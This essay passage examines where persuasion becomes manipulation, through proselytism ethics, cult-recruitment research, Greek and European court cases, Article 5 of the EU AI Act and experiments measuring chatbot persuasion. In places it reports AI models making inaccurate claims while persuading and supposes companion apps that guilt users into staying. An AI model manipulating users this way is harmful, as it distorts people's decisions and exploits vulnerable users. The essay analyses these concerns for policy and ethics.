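Psychological pressure is harder to define. Edgar Schein, who studied American civilians held prisoner in China, said their captors coerced them into letting themselves be persuaded, through "unusually intense and prolonged persuasion" that they could not avoid. Thiessen asks how intense and how prolonged persuasion must be to count as coercive. Any cutoff would look arbitrary, because if ten hours of argument is coercive, nine and a half probably is too.

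The sociologist Richard Ofshe suggested a different criterion, an intense attack that destabilises a person's sense of self. But anyone who changes religion has to rethink beliefs that may have been central for decades, so an honest talk with a Baptist neighbour can also be destabilising. Ofshe and the psychologist Margaret Singer also pointed to coordination, a planned programme of techniques that are coercive in combination. In a later article with Marsha Addis, Singer acknowledged that sales programmes and political campaigns plan their influence too. Singer and Addis thought cults differed because they made intense and frequent efforts to control a recruit's surroundings and cut off dissenting voices, but this distinction again relies on intensity, which was the problem with Ofshe's first criterion.

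Thiessen adds the example of state schools, which separate children from their usual company and put them in an environment adults designed to influence them. Wakefield makes the same point about universities, where sanctions and a bureaucracy back up what authority figures say. Few people call either coercive persuasion.

The comparison with schools is less damaging than Thiessen thinks. Pupils go home to parents who may contradict the teacher, and outsiders can find out what the school teaches. An election campaign may plan its messages as carefully as a sect does, but voters also hear its rivals and can turn off the television. So planning alone doesn't make persuasion wrong. Whether people can leave and hear the other side seems to matter more. Those are also matters of degree, but an observer can check them, which isn't possible with a term like "intense".

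Robbins's *Reconceptualizing Cults* gives a reason to make freedom to leave the first criterion. Scholars based the models of coercive persuasion on settings such as prisoner-of-war camps, where captors had physical control. Cults generally lack that control, and many members seem to leave voluntarily. A chatbot has even less control over its user, although someone who consults no other source may not hear the other side.

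Vague words also make accusations easy. Thiessen and Schirrmacher (2018), in *An Evangelical View of Proselytism*, complain that the World Council of Churches condemned psychological pressure and the exploitation of loneliness without saying what counts as either. If a congregation is kind to a lonely man and he joins it, it has not necessarily exploited him. They want critics to say exactly what they object to, but admit that their own rules against coercion and exploitation are no more exact. Vagueness does more harm in a criminal statute than in a voluntary code, which is one reason Thiessen prefers codes.

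Thiessen thinks ethical persuasion can be told apart from manipulation even though the criteria are vague. He would keep a scale between them, provided it starts with entirely innocent persuasion, because most people can then agree about the two ends. Flirty fishing belongs at the manipulative end, and a Jehovah's Witness standing quietly on a Denver street corner with a magazine belongs at the innocent end. He recommends judging the cases in between one by one, since he expects people to agree on cases more readily than on principles. He still keeps the principles, because agreement about cases depends on them, but he accepts that some are broader than others. "Love your neighbour", for example, is very general, and several of the Ten Commandments spell out parts of it. He cites Aristotle's advice to seek only as much precision as the subject allows.

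This is a sensible answer, but it doesn't settle most real disputes, since few people disagree about the man on the street corner. Judging case by case also requires somebody who knows the case. A missionary can take account of the person in front of him, but an AI developer cannot sit in on every conversation and has to make most of the judgements beforehand. Langone wanted a committee to compile a casebook on the ethics of proselytising, using episodes supplied by former cult members, cult critics, evangelists and students. Worked examples of that kind would probably help a developer more than another attempt to define "excessive".

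### Friendship begun in order to convert

In friendship evangelism, church members befriend people who don't go to church, hoping to bring them in. Jacob Loewen, an anthropologist and long-time missionary, worried that the friendship easily becomes bait.

Suppose Ruth's church encourages its members to make friends outside it. She starts running with Daniel, a neighbour who has just divorced and is glad of the company, and after four months she invites him to a service. She has not threatened him, paid him or told him anything false. Thiessen's inducement criterion lists money, gifts and privileges but not companionship, which Daniel may value more than any of them.

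The dignity criterion doesn't settle the matter. Kant's rule forbids using a person merely as a means, but all friends use each other to some extent, and Ruth may really like running with Daniel. Thiessen concedes that it is very difficult to tell whether a friendship is genuine. The motivation criterion doesn't help much either, because if Ruth believes that Daniel's soul is in danger, she is acting from love.

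The Golden Rule is a better test for manipulation. In Patheos' *Friendship Evangelism* (2014), a Christian blogger describes finding an online guide to turning a Christian into an atheist, which recommended befriending the person first. The blogger thinks the goal is evil, but also finds the tactic itself "kind of creepy". Under the Golden Rule, Christians who react the same way have a reason not to use the tactic on their neighbours.

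Openness helps too. Threlfall-Holmes (2020), like the Christian Muslim Forum, wants guests to face no surprises, such as an unannounced ten-minute talk from the bishop at a quiz night. By the same reasoning, Ruth should mention fairly early that she hopes Daniel will come to church one day. How she responds if he says no also matters. In one of Thiessen's examples, a Jewish woman rejects a Christian colleague's argument for his faith, and their friendship still flourishes. If Ruth loses interest in running once Daniel has declined, Loewen's worry was justified.

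Ruth's friendship therefore seems acceptable if she is open about her hope and would keep running with Daniel after a refusal. The drawback of the second condition is that Daniel learns whether she meets it only after he has grown attached to her. But he can check both conditions without knowing what she privately feels, and people could check the same things in a companion app, whether or not such an app can be fond of anyone.

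### How well did high-pressure recruitment work?

Critics of cults often assumed that psychological pressure was close to irresistible. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls that from the mid-1970s anxious parents heard that new religions had used nearly irresistible and irreversible techniques on their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers", sometimes tens of thousands of dollars or pounds, to kidnap the converts and lock them up until they gave up their new beliefs. In November 1978 Jim Jones and over 900 followers died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown in Guyana. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that talk of brainwashing met with considerably more sympathy afterwards.

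Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the Unification Church at the suggestion of a member who was unhappy with what outsiders were writing. She needed about two years to begin on her own terms, which included independent funding and a full list of British members from which to choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and control groups. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* gives the survey samples as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

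The best-known part of the study followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), the hosts never left a guest alone and bombarded them with flattering attention. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose.

About 90 percent of those who attended did not join. According to The Spectator, 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later. An American study of 104 potential converts around the same time had very similar results. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". That removed much of the excuse for kidnapping converts, since most would have left by themselves. Barker adds that kidnapped converts often went back more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents.

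Defenders of the brainwashing theory interpret the same numbers differently. Martin, Pile and colleagues (1998), in *Overcoming the Bondage of Revictimization*, found it remarkable that almost 4 percent stayed after so short a programme. By their account, only about 1 percent of the people at Billy Graham's rallies answer the call to come forward, and those people then go home to their families and jobs. The comparison is loose, because people who agree to a residential workshop have already shown some interest, and many people at a Graham rally were presumably Christians already. Martin and colleagues also argue that mind control should be defined by its conditions rather than its results, so a programme can qualify even if most participants leave.

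A theory defined in that way is hard to test, because no failure rate could count against it. Its defenders still have a point about ethics, since a fraud that deceives only one person in twenty-five is still a fraud. Barker's figures refute the claim that nobody could resist, but they do not show that the recruiters treated anyone properly. Similarly, evidence that a chatbot changed few minds would not by itself show that its methods were ethical, and a small percentage of several million users is still a lot of people.

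Both sides had weaknesses in their evidence. Barker's 1986 survey of the field found that psychologists and psychiatrists mostly supported the brainwashing theory and sociologists mostly dismissed it, with exceptions in each camp. The theory's supporters had seldom studied current members and relied on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed, who tend to condemn their old groups more strongly than people who left voluntarily. Barker also criticised her fellow researchers because few used control groups. Her opponents called her a cult apologist, and she had defended scholars who attended conferences sponsored by the Unification Church. Her basic figures still look sound, and Martin and colleagues use them in their argument. It is less clear how well London represents other places, since critics thought the church's recruiters at Booneville in California were unusually systematic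 and effective.

Some scholars have shifted the debate from why people join groups to what keeps them there. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki treated brainwashing as one of several things that make a group hard to leave, and asked why people feel trapped in a group they are nominally free to quit. His analysis gives some support to the Christian Muslim Forum's rule against harassing members who leave. High turnover is a problem for the theory, however, and Barker later found that most of the first generation raised in the Unification Church had also left.

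Thiessen relies on figures like Barker's when he argues that recruits to cults keep their capacity to choose. Dowhower, a Lutheran pastor who has belonged to an association concerned with cults for over thirty years, agrees with all fifteen of Thiessen's criteria but wonders whether he has ever met a cult victim or the victim's family. Thiessen does praise the association for publicising cults that recruit unethically, but Dowhower still has reason to complain, because people can keep the capacity to choose and still be seriously harmed by the way a group recruited them. Objecting to such recruitment doesn't require a theory of brainwashing. For example, critics of the Unification Church accused its recruiters of "heavenly deception", or lying for a holy purpose. Under Thiessen's truthfulness criterion, such lies are wrong even if they persuade no one.

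## What happened when the distinction was written into law?

Signatories to a voluntary code police themselves. Greece instead passed a criminal statute against proselytism, and its courts spent decades deciding which attempts to convert people should be punished with prison.

### The Greek statute

In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights traced Greece's ban on proselytism to the Orthodox Church's complaint that a Bible society was aiming Protestant propaganda at Orthodox pupils. The constitution of 1844 forbade "proselytism and any other action against the dominant religion". Proselytism became a crime only in 1938, under the dictator Ioannis Metaxas, whose government amended the law in 1939. The democratic constitution of 1975 extended the ban to protect every "known religion", but successive governments kept the Metaxas law.

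The law punished any "direct or indirect" attempt to interfere with the beliefs of someone of another religion, if the missionary meant to undermine that person's faith and used certain means. The penalty was prison and a fine, followed by six months to a year of police supervision. Committing the offence in a school or a charity made it more serious.

One of the listed means was inducement, which included the promise of a benefit and "moral support or material assistance". Greek judges counted a scholarship for study abroad as an inducement. Even before the statute, they had condemned an offer of cheap housing to Orthodox refugees on condition that they join the Uniate church, which follows Eastern rites but accepts the Pope's authority. Those offers look like bribes, but moral support is different, since most religions tell their members to give it to anyone in trouble.

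Another was fraud. A court in Florina convicted Jehovah's Witnesses of entering homes by posing as Christians who wanted to spread the New Testament. Jehovah's Witnesses do consider themselves Christians, so they believed what the court treated as a lie.

The last item was taking advantage of a person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". Judges used it against people who gave free booklets to "illiterate peasants" or young schoolchildren. In 1978, however, the Court of Cassation, Greece's highest criminal court, ruled that being an illiterate peasant did not prove naivety. Trust and need are present in most friendships and nearly all pastoral care, so much depended on how judges interpreted "taking advantage". To apply "low intellect", a judge had to declare publicly that a particular citizen was unintelligent.

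Some convictions fit none of these descriptions. In 1956 the Court of Cassation upheld a case against people who had sent booklets to Orthodox priests, who must have been experienced in doctrine. The definition began with "in particular", so until 1975 the court treated its list of means as examples only. Other judges were more liberal. The Supreme Administrative Court held in 1953 that purely spiritual teaching was lawful even if it exposed the errors of other religions and drew their members away, and in the 1980s several courts acquitted Witnesses who had handed out booklets or explained their beliefs without deceiving anyone.

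Greek police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, according to figures that the Greek government did not challenge before the European Court of Human Rights. Courts convicted 208 of them, fewer than one in twenty. Those who were acquitted had still been arrested, so the police affected the lives of Witnesses in Greece much more than the judges did.

### A quarter of an hour in Sitia

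Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman from Crete, had joined the Jehovah's Witnesses in 1936. Police had arrested him more than sixty times, and he was the first Witness convicted under Metaxas's laws. On 2 March 1986 he and his wife called on Georgia Kyriakaki in Sitia. They told her they brought good news, talked about the Swedish politician Olof Palme and about pacifism, and read to her from a religious booklet. They stayed for ten or fifteen minutes. Kyriakaki's husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, informed the police, who held Kokkinakis and his wife at the station overnight.

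The local criminal court sentenced Mr and Mrs Kokkinakis to four months each, convertible into a payment, and ordered the destruction of four booklets. On appeal the judges acquitted Mrs Kokkinakis, who had only accompanied her husband, and reduced his sentence to three months. They found that he had taken advantage of Mrs Kyriakaki's inexperience, low intellect and naivety by analysing scripture so skilfully that she, without "adequate grounding in doctrine", could not challenge him. One appeal judge dissented because he saw no evidence that Mrs Kyriakaki, a cantor's wife, was especially naive or ignorant of Orthodox teaching. Mrs Kyriakaki testified that she had not understood much of what she heard and that it had not influenced her beliefs.

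The appeal court's reasoning makes a good argument evidence of guilt whenever the listener knows less than the speaker. A similar rule for chatbots would prohibit almost every explanation they give.

Mrs Kyriakaki's better complaint was that she would not have let the couple in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses. The Oslo Coalition's rule on openness about affiliation would support her. The Greek courts gave this little weight and convicted Kokkinakis for exploiting her supposed weakness.

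He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 9 of the Convention protects the freedom to change one's religion and to "manifest" it. A state may restrict manifestation only by law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society. In 1993 the judges ruled six to three that Greece had violated Article 9. They said that freedom to manifest a religion includes, in principle, the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the freedom to change religion would probably remain "a dead letter".

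The judges still accepted much of the Greek government's case. They found, by eight votes to one, that the offence was defined clearly enough, since published court decisions had clarified its vague wording. They also agreed that protecting other people's rights was a legitimate aim. Greece lost because the judges did not find this particular conviction necessary.

To decide that, the judges distinguished Christian witness from improper proselytism, drawing both descriptions from the World Council of Churches' 1956 report. Improper proselytism could include offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and even violence or brainwashing. The Greek statute was acceptable "if and in so far as" it punished only improper proselytism, which the judges said they did not have to define "in the abstract". The Greek courts had erred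 by repeating the statute's words without specifying how Kokkinakis's methods were improper.

The requirement to specify is a good one, and it would suit accusations against AI systems too. Anyone who says a chatbot manipulated a user should be able to point to what it did. But a missionary who wants to stay within the law needs to know beforehand which methods are improper, and he could learn little about that from the ruling. It was also odd for a secular court to decide what a state may punish by relying on the 1956 report, which churches had written to restrain their own members.

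### The judges disagree

Six of the nine judges dissented or wrote their own opinions, and those six disagreed about whether the law should deal with proselytising at all.

Judge Pettiti voted with the majority but thought the statute itself violated Article 9, because it allowed a court to punish "the slightest attempt" to convince someone. He objected to the state assessing a person's weakness to convict whoever had spoken to them, a power that an authoritarian government could easily abuse. He thought ordinary law gave enough protection, through misrepresentation, injury, tax and welfare law for adults and precise criminal provisions for children. In his view, believers were free to proselytise even in ways that were "not respectable", as long as they did not coerce people or use manipulative techniques.

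Pettiti also regretted that his colleagues had not defined improper proselytism, and he thought statements by the World Council of Churches and the Second Vatican Council would have helped them do so. They would have helped less than he hoped, because they are no more exact than the statute about what makes pressure improper, and "manipulative techniques" needs a definition as much as "not respectable" does.

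Judge Valticos, the Greek member of the court, dissented. He argued that one person's religious freedom ends where another's begins, and that the freedom to manifest a religion allows people to practise it but gives them no right to "combat and alter the religion of others". He saw Kokkinakis as a "specialist in conversion" who swooped on a naive woman, and he described what the statute forbade as a kind of rape of other people's beliefs. He would have advised the government to prosecute only systematic and persistent campaigns, not harmless conversations.

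Valticos's language is harsh on both of the people he describes, but many householders would share the feeling behind it. People have an interest in being left alone with their beliefs, and someone who has made the same doorstep speech hundreds of times has an advantage over someone hearing it for the first time. Judges Foighel and Loizou also dissented, but on narrower grounds. They accepted a right to teach one's religion, but thought that teaching required openness and that Kokkinakis had got in under false pretences and abused his host's hospitality. Their argument leaves room for honest evangelism, while Valticos's leaves hardly any. In a later case, he said that any deliberate attempt to change someone's religion, beyond a mere exchange of views, was improper by definition.

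Judge Martens agreed that Greece had violated Article 9, but he thought the law itself was dangerous. He argued that a state must be neutral between religions, so it has no standard for calling one way of spreading a faith proper and another improper. It must also assume that adults can decide for themselves. He found the law's wording alarmingly loose. "In particular" let prosecutors go beyond the definition, "indirect attempt" could mean nearly anything, and he doubted whether anyone can proclaim a faith without implying that other people's beliefs are wrong. He wrote that in a climate of intolerance such a law was "a perfect and dangerous instrument for repressing heterodox minorities". He did not trust the case law to correct it, because judges can change their minds when politics change.

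Martens examined the evidence more closely than the majority did. The Greek courts had only a vague idea of what Kokkinakis had said, and they relied on one witness, whose account Kokkinakis and his wife denied. Martens thought there had been "a trivial lie" at worst, which could justify no more than a charge of disturbing domestic peace, if the criminal law applied at all. He thought even someone under pressure to join a religious group should normally go to the civil courts, unless the pressure amounted to an ordinary crime such as assault.

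That last step is harsh on people with little money or confidence, who are most likely to give in to pressure. On the statute itself, though, the arrest figures support Martens. His argument from neutrality is specific to religion, because no government can test whether the Kingdom of Heaven is near. A government can test whether a pill cures arthritis, so the argument gives a company selling pills by chatbot much less protection than it gives Kokkinakis.

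### Officers, airmen and civilians

In 1998 the court decided a case in which the proselytisers had real power over some of their listeners. *Larissis* (1998), published by CESNUR, an Italian centre for the study of new religions, reproduces the judgment. Dimitrios Larissis, Savvas Mandalarides and Ioannis Sarandis were Pentecostals and officers in the same unit of the Greek air force. A military court had convicted them under the 1938 statute for trying to convert airmen and civilians.

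Airman Antoniadis testified that two of the officers had drawn him into religious discussions about seven times, and that he felt obliged to take part because of their rank. Airman Kokkalis counted about thirty discussions with one officer and fifty with another, both of whom had at first hidden that they were not Orthodox. He called them very good officers who were always polite, but said their approaches bothered him.

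The judges found no threats and no inducements. They reasoned that military rank affects every conversation between an officer and a subordinate, who may find it hard to rebuff a superior or walk away. An "innocuous exchange of ideas" between civilians could therefore amount to harassment in a barracks. They added that not every religious discussion between people of unequal rank is harassment, but these two airmen had felt pressure, "even if this pressure was not consciously applied". The judges let the convictions stand by eight votes to one. They considered the penalties mild; the officers would have to pay only if they offended again within three years.

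The officers had replied that the airmen were adults, old enough to die for their country, and that a ban on evangelising anyone but equals would severely limit religious freedom. That worry is reasonable, since few people are exactly equal. The judges' reasoning addresses it because it depends on how hard it was for the airmen to leave the conversation. A professor who mentions her faith to a student over coffee also outranks her listener, but the student can usually change the subject.

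The judges found, by seven votes to two, that Greece had violated the rights of two of the officers by convicting them for approaching civilians. Mandalarides had gone to the Baïramis family's house, where a relative was raving that he saw the devil in his wife. The man grew calm when Mandalarides arrived, which impressed the family. Mandalarides then preached to them and their neighbours, none of whom had been obliged to listen.

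The other civilian, Anastassia Zounara, sought out the officers after her husband had joined their church and her family life with him had broken down. She wanted to understand why he had joined. According to her statement, over about five months they told her they could predict the future and that she and her children were possessed by the devil. She developed psychological problems and finally cut all ties with the officers. The judges accepted that she had been in distress but did not think her condition called for special protection. They inferred from the fact that she eventually cut ties that the officers had not put improper pressure on her.

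That inference is weak. People often get away from those who mistreat them, and their leaving doesn't show that the treatment was proper. Applying most of the codes would reverse the court's judgments of the officers' conduct. The Christian Muslim Forum's rule against manipulating people in a personal crisis fits Mrs Zounara's case exactly, whereas the conversations with Kokkalis break few of the rules apart from the one on openness. But the judges were deciding what a state may punish, and it is at least easier to establish that someone was free to walk away than that a conversation harmed their marriage or their mind.

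### Airman Kafkas

Nikolaos Kafkas served under Sarandis in 1988 and 1989. He told the appeal court that he was the one who approached Sarandis, to ask why Sarandis was so peaceful. Sarandis said it came from reading the Gospel. At the officers' suggestion, Kafkas began to read the Bible. He noticed differences from Orthodox teaching and took his questions to the officers. He said they never pressed him to join their church, and that he first visited it after leaving the air force.

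His father gave a different account. He said his son had stopped seeing his friends, spent long hours in his room with the Bible and taped sermons, and left home after his parents followed him to the Pentecostal church. Twenty days later the young man came back, returned to Orthodoxy and said the officers had used their rank to convert him. When the father went on a trip, his son became a Pentecostal again.

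The trial court had heard only Kafkas's father, because Kafkas's wife was ill and he could not attend. The appeal court heard Kafkas himself and still adopted the trial court's reasoning. The judges in Strasbourg deferred to the appeal court by seven votes to two, and concluded that Kafkas "must have felt to a certain extent constrained". Judge van Dijk, dissenting, agreed that a court may presume undue influence when an officer converts a subordinate, but wanted the officer to be able to rebut the presumption. He could not see why the Greek judges doubted Kafkas and believed his father, who had presumably disliked the conversion. He also asked why his colleagues trusted the Greek courts about the airmen after rejecting their findings about the civilians.

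Van Dijk had the better argument on this evidence. But someone whom an officer had successfully manipulated might also testify that nobody had pressed him. If courts ignore what converts say, they can never recognize that a subordinate freely adopted his superior's religion, but if they accept it without question, the most effective manipulators go free. The same problem would arise with a companion app user who insists that he raised the subject himself and that the app only answered his questions.

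The case also showed that the 1993 ruling had changed little. Two months after that ruling, the Court of Cassation upheld the officers' convictions and again said the statute's list of means was not exhaustive. Judge Repik, who dissented, pointed out that the Greek courts had drawn no distinction between airmen and civilians, so the officers could not have known that only one kind of conversation was criminal. Massimo Introvigne, the managing director of CESNUR, counted this as the fourth major religious liberty case that Greece had lost in Strasbourg.

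### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a short list of practices that it bans outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a think tank on data protection, the ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
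- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided;
- the resulting behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

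There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Article 5(1)(b) has the same structure, but applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, instead of those that use a manipulative technique.

The Act does not define "subliminal" or "purposefully manipulative". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the guidelines, manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. Despite the word "purposefully", nobody needs to have intended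 the manipulation. A companion app that had learned in training to make users feel guilty about leaving could therefore count as manipulative, unless the effect was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

The European Commission's guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), lawful persuasion means presenting arguments or information that may appeal to emotion as well as reason, while explaining what the system is for and how it works. Wiggin, another law firm, adds the user's consent and compliance with other laws as signs that a system's persuasion is lawful.

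Harm can be financial, physical or psychological. Its significance depends on factors such as its severity, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the person is. The guidelines' examples of exploitation include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them ever riskier challenges, and a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with cognitive disabilities towards expensive medical products. A music service that detects a listener's mood and suggests songs to match is acceptable if it doesn't suggest too many depressing ones.

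The bans have applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, member states said they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked. Some countries were still choosing the authorities that would apply them. The Commission's August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes a new complaints tool and divides the work between the Commission's AI Office and national regulators, but mentions no case. By December 2026 the bans had been enforceable for only four months, so any verdict on Article 5 has to rest mostly on its wording.

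### Does Article 5 avoid the Greek statute's faults?

| | Greek statute | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden means | Inducement, fraud or taking advantage of a weakness | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability |
| Whom it protects | Anyone of a different religious persuasion | Anyone | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation |
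| Intention | The aim of undermining beliefs | None needed if the effect is there | None needed if the effect is there |
| Harm | None needed | Significant, and actual or reasonably likely | Significant, and actual or reasonably likely |
| Penalty | Prison, a fine and police supervision | A fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of yearly worldwide turnover | The same |

The most important improvement is the harm requirement. Kokkinakis's visit did not change Mrs Kyriakaki's beliefs or cause her any loss, and he still received a prison sentence. Under Article 5 a regulator would have to show a distorted decision and significant harm, or at least that both were reasonably likely. This also partly answers Martens, because an official who asks whether a user lost her savings does not have to decide whose religion is true. The vulnerabilities that Article 5(1)(b) lists are also easier to verify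 than naivety or low intellect, and a court can establish one of them, the user's age, without insulting anyone.

Article 5 does less to fix vagueness. "Purposefully manipulative" is about as vague as "taking advantage", and people have to look outside the law to learn what either phrase means. Martens's warning that interpretations can change with the political mood applies even more to guidelines that aren't binding. But the stakes are lower, because the likely defendant is a company with lawyers rather than an elderly man carrying booklets.

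Because Article 5 requires harm, it mostly doesn't cover changes of belief. Suppose a chatbot had done what the air force officers did. If it brought up religion with a user like Kokkalis eighty times and merely bothered him, the ban would not apply. If it told a woman in Mrs Zounara's position that her children were possessed, and she made a damaging decision as a result and fell ill, the ban quite possibly would apply. Article 5 depends mainly on the consequences, whereas the judges in Strasbourg looked at rank and the freedom to leave, and so let Greece punish the officers for what they did to Kokkalis but not for what they did to Mrs Zounara.

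Political persuasion also falls largely outside the Act's ban. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political messages could affect them significantly without causing significant harm in the Act's sense. The effect on each individual also has to be significant, so a system that influenced a million voters very slightly would probably fall outside the ban, even if it changed an election result. Some respondents to a 2025 European Commission public consultation wanted a ban on AI-generated personas for political messaging, but the Commission decided that the practice did not meet the threshold.

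Other laws fill part of the gap. EU consumer law covers misleading sales practices, data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and the Digital Services Act bans deceptive interface design on online platforms. This is close to what Pettiti recommended, which was to use ordinary rules against particular wrongs instead of a general offence of improper persuasion. But these rules protect people mainly as customers and users, and they offer less protection to someone who acquires a new political or religious conviction from a chatbot without spending anything.

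The harm requirement also does not keep regulators out of religious disputes altogether, because psychological harm is partly a matter of opinion. Kafkas's father thought his son had lost his friends, his studies and his will, but Kafkas said he had found officers whose answers convinced him. If a chatbot had converted him, a regulator would still have to decide which of them to believe.

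## How does an AI system that persuades differ from a missionary?

Eileen Barker could count how many workshop guests joined the Unification Church. Researchers who study AI persuasion usually measure a smaller change, in people's answers on a rating scale after a conversation. But they can randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral chat, so they have a much better idea of what the persuasion itself did.

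### How far do AI systems move people?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested AI persuasion on a hard case, belief in conspiracy theories. They asked people to explain a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against each person's specific reasons. They found that belief fell by an average of 20 percent after three rounds. It fell by 1 percent in the control group, which chatted about neutral subjects such as the merits of cats and dogs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024).

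Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had participants debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. With this information, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents, and the researchers first reported that it was also more persuasive than GPT-4 without it. Their 2026 *Author Correction* withdrew the second result because of a calculation error, so the experiment doesn't establish that the personal details helped.

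The largest experiments so far took place in Britain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 adults about 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven. A conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model did.

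Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested persuasion about candidates as well as policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, their chatbots argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the shift in voters' views was small but larger than the average effect of political advertising. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points on a 100-point scale, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

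*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Its 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a £1,000 prize, but AI still moved listeners 4.6 points further. Many of the debaters competed again after two four-hour coaching sessions on the model that had beaten them, and lost by 4.1 points.

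AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and they gave about 15p more after talking to the AI. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also changed what people did as well as what they thought. But all the contests with canvassers and debaters used typed messages. A canvasser who is good on a doorstep can't use facial expressions or tone of voice in a chat window, and neither could a missionary.

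| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2,190 | Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 20 percent | No fading after two months |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | 900 | With personal data, GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds than a human opponent of winning greater agreement | Not reported |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
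| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (US election) | More than 2,300 | 2 to 3 points | About a third remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (opinions only) | 4,055 | 12.9 points among those who answered again later | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

Points are on a scale from 0 to 100. The human persuaders' effect in the 2026 experiments also faded over time and was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

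### What does the persuading?

The evidence suggests that AI gains little persuasive power from knowing about each listener, although people have often feared that it would persuade by exploiting such knowledge. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of giving models personal information, and none increased persuasion by as much as one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailored messages.

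A model instructed to supply facts and evidence was more persuasive than one instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by about seven percentage points. When they told it to avoid facts, the gain was about two and a half points.

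The contest with the debaters gives more support to this explanation. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners also found the slower version less understanding and less enjoyable to talk to, so the number of claims may not fully explain the result. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell the most.

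The claims don't have to be true to persuade. Across the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. One version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to explain the added persuasiveness, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 election and policy papers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that makes many claims probably just gets more of them wrong.

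In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the other side had made things up. Since listeners cannot enforce the codes' rule against misrepresentation, the rule has to bind whoever builds or deploys the system.

### What paid conversations cannot show

Most of these participants were paid to talk about a subject someone else had chosen. In the election experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Few voters choose to spend 15 minutes discussing immigration with a chatbot, and those who do will also hear from other people.

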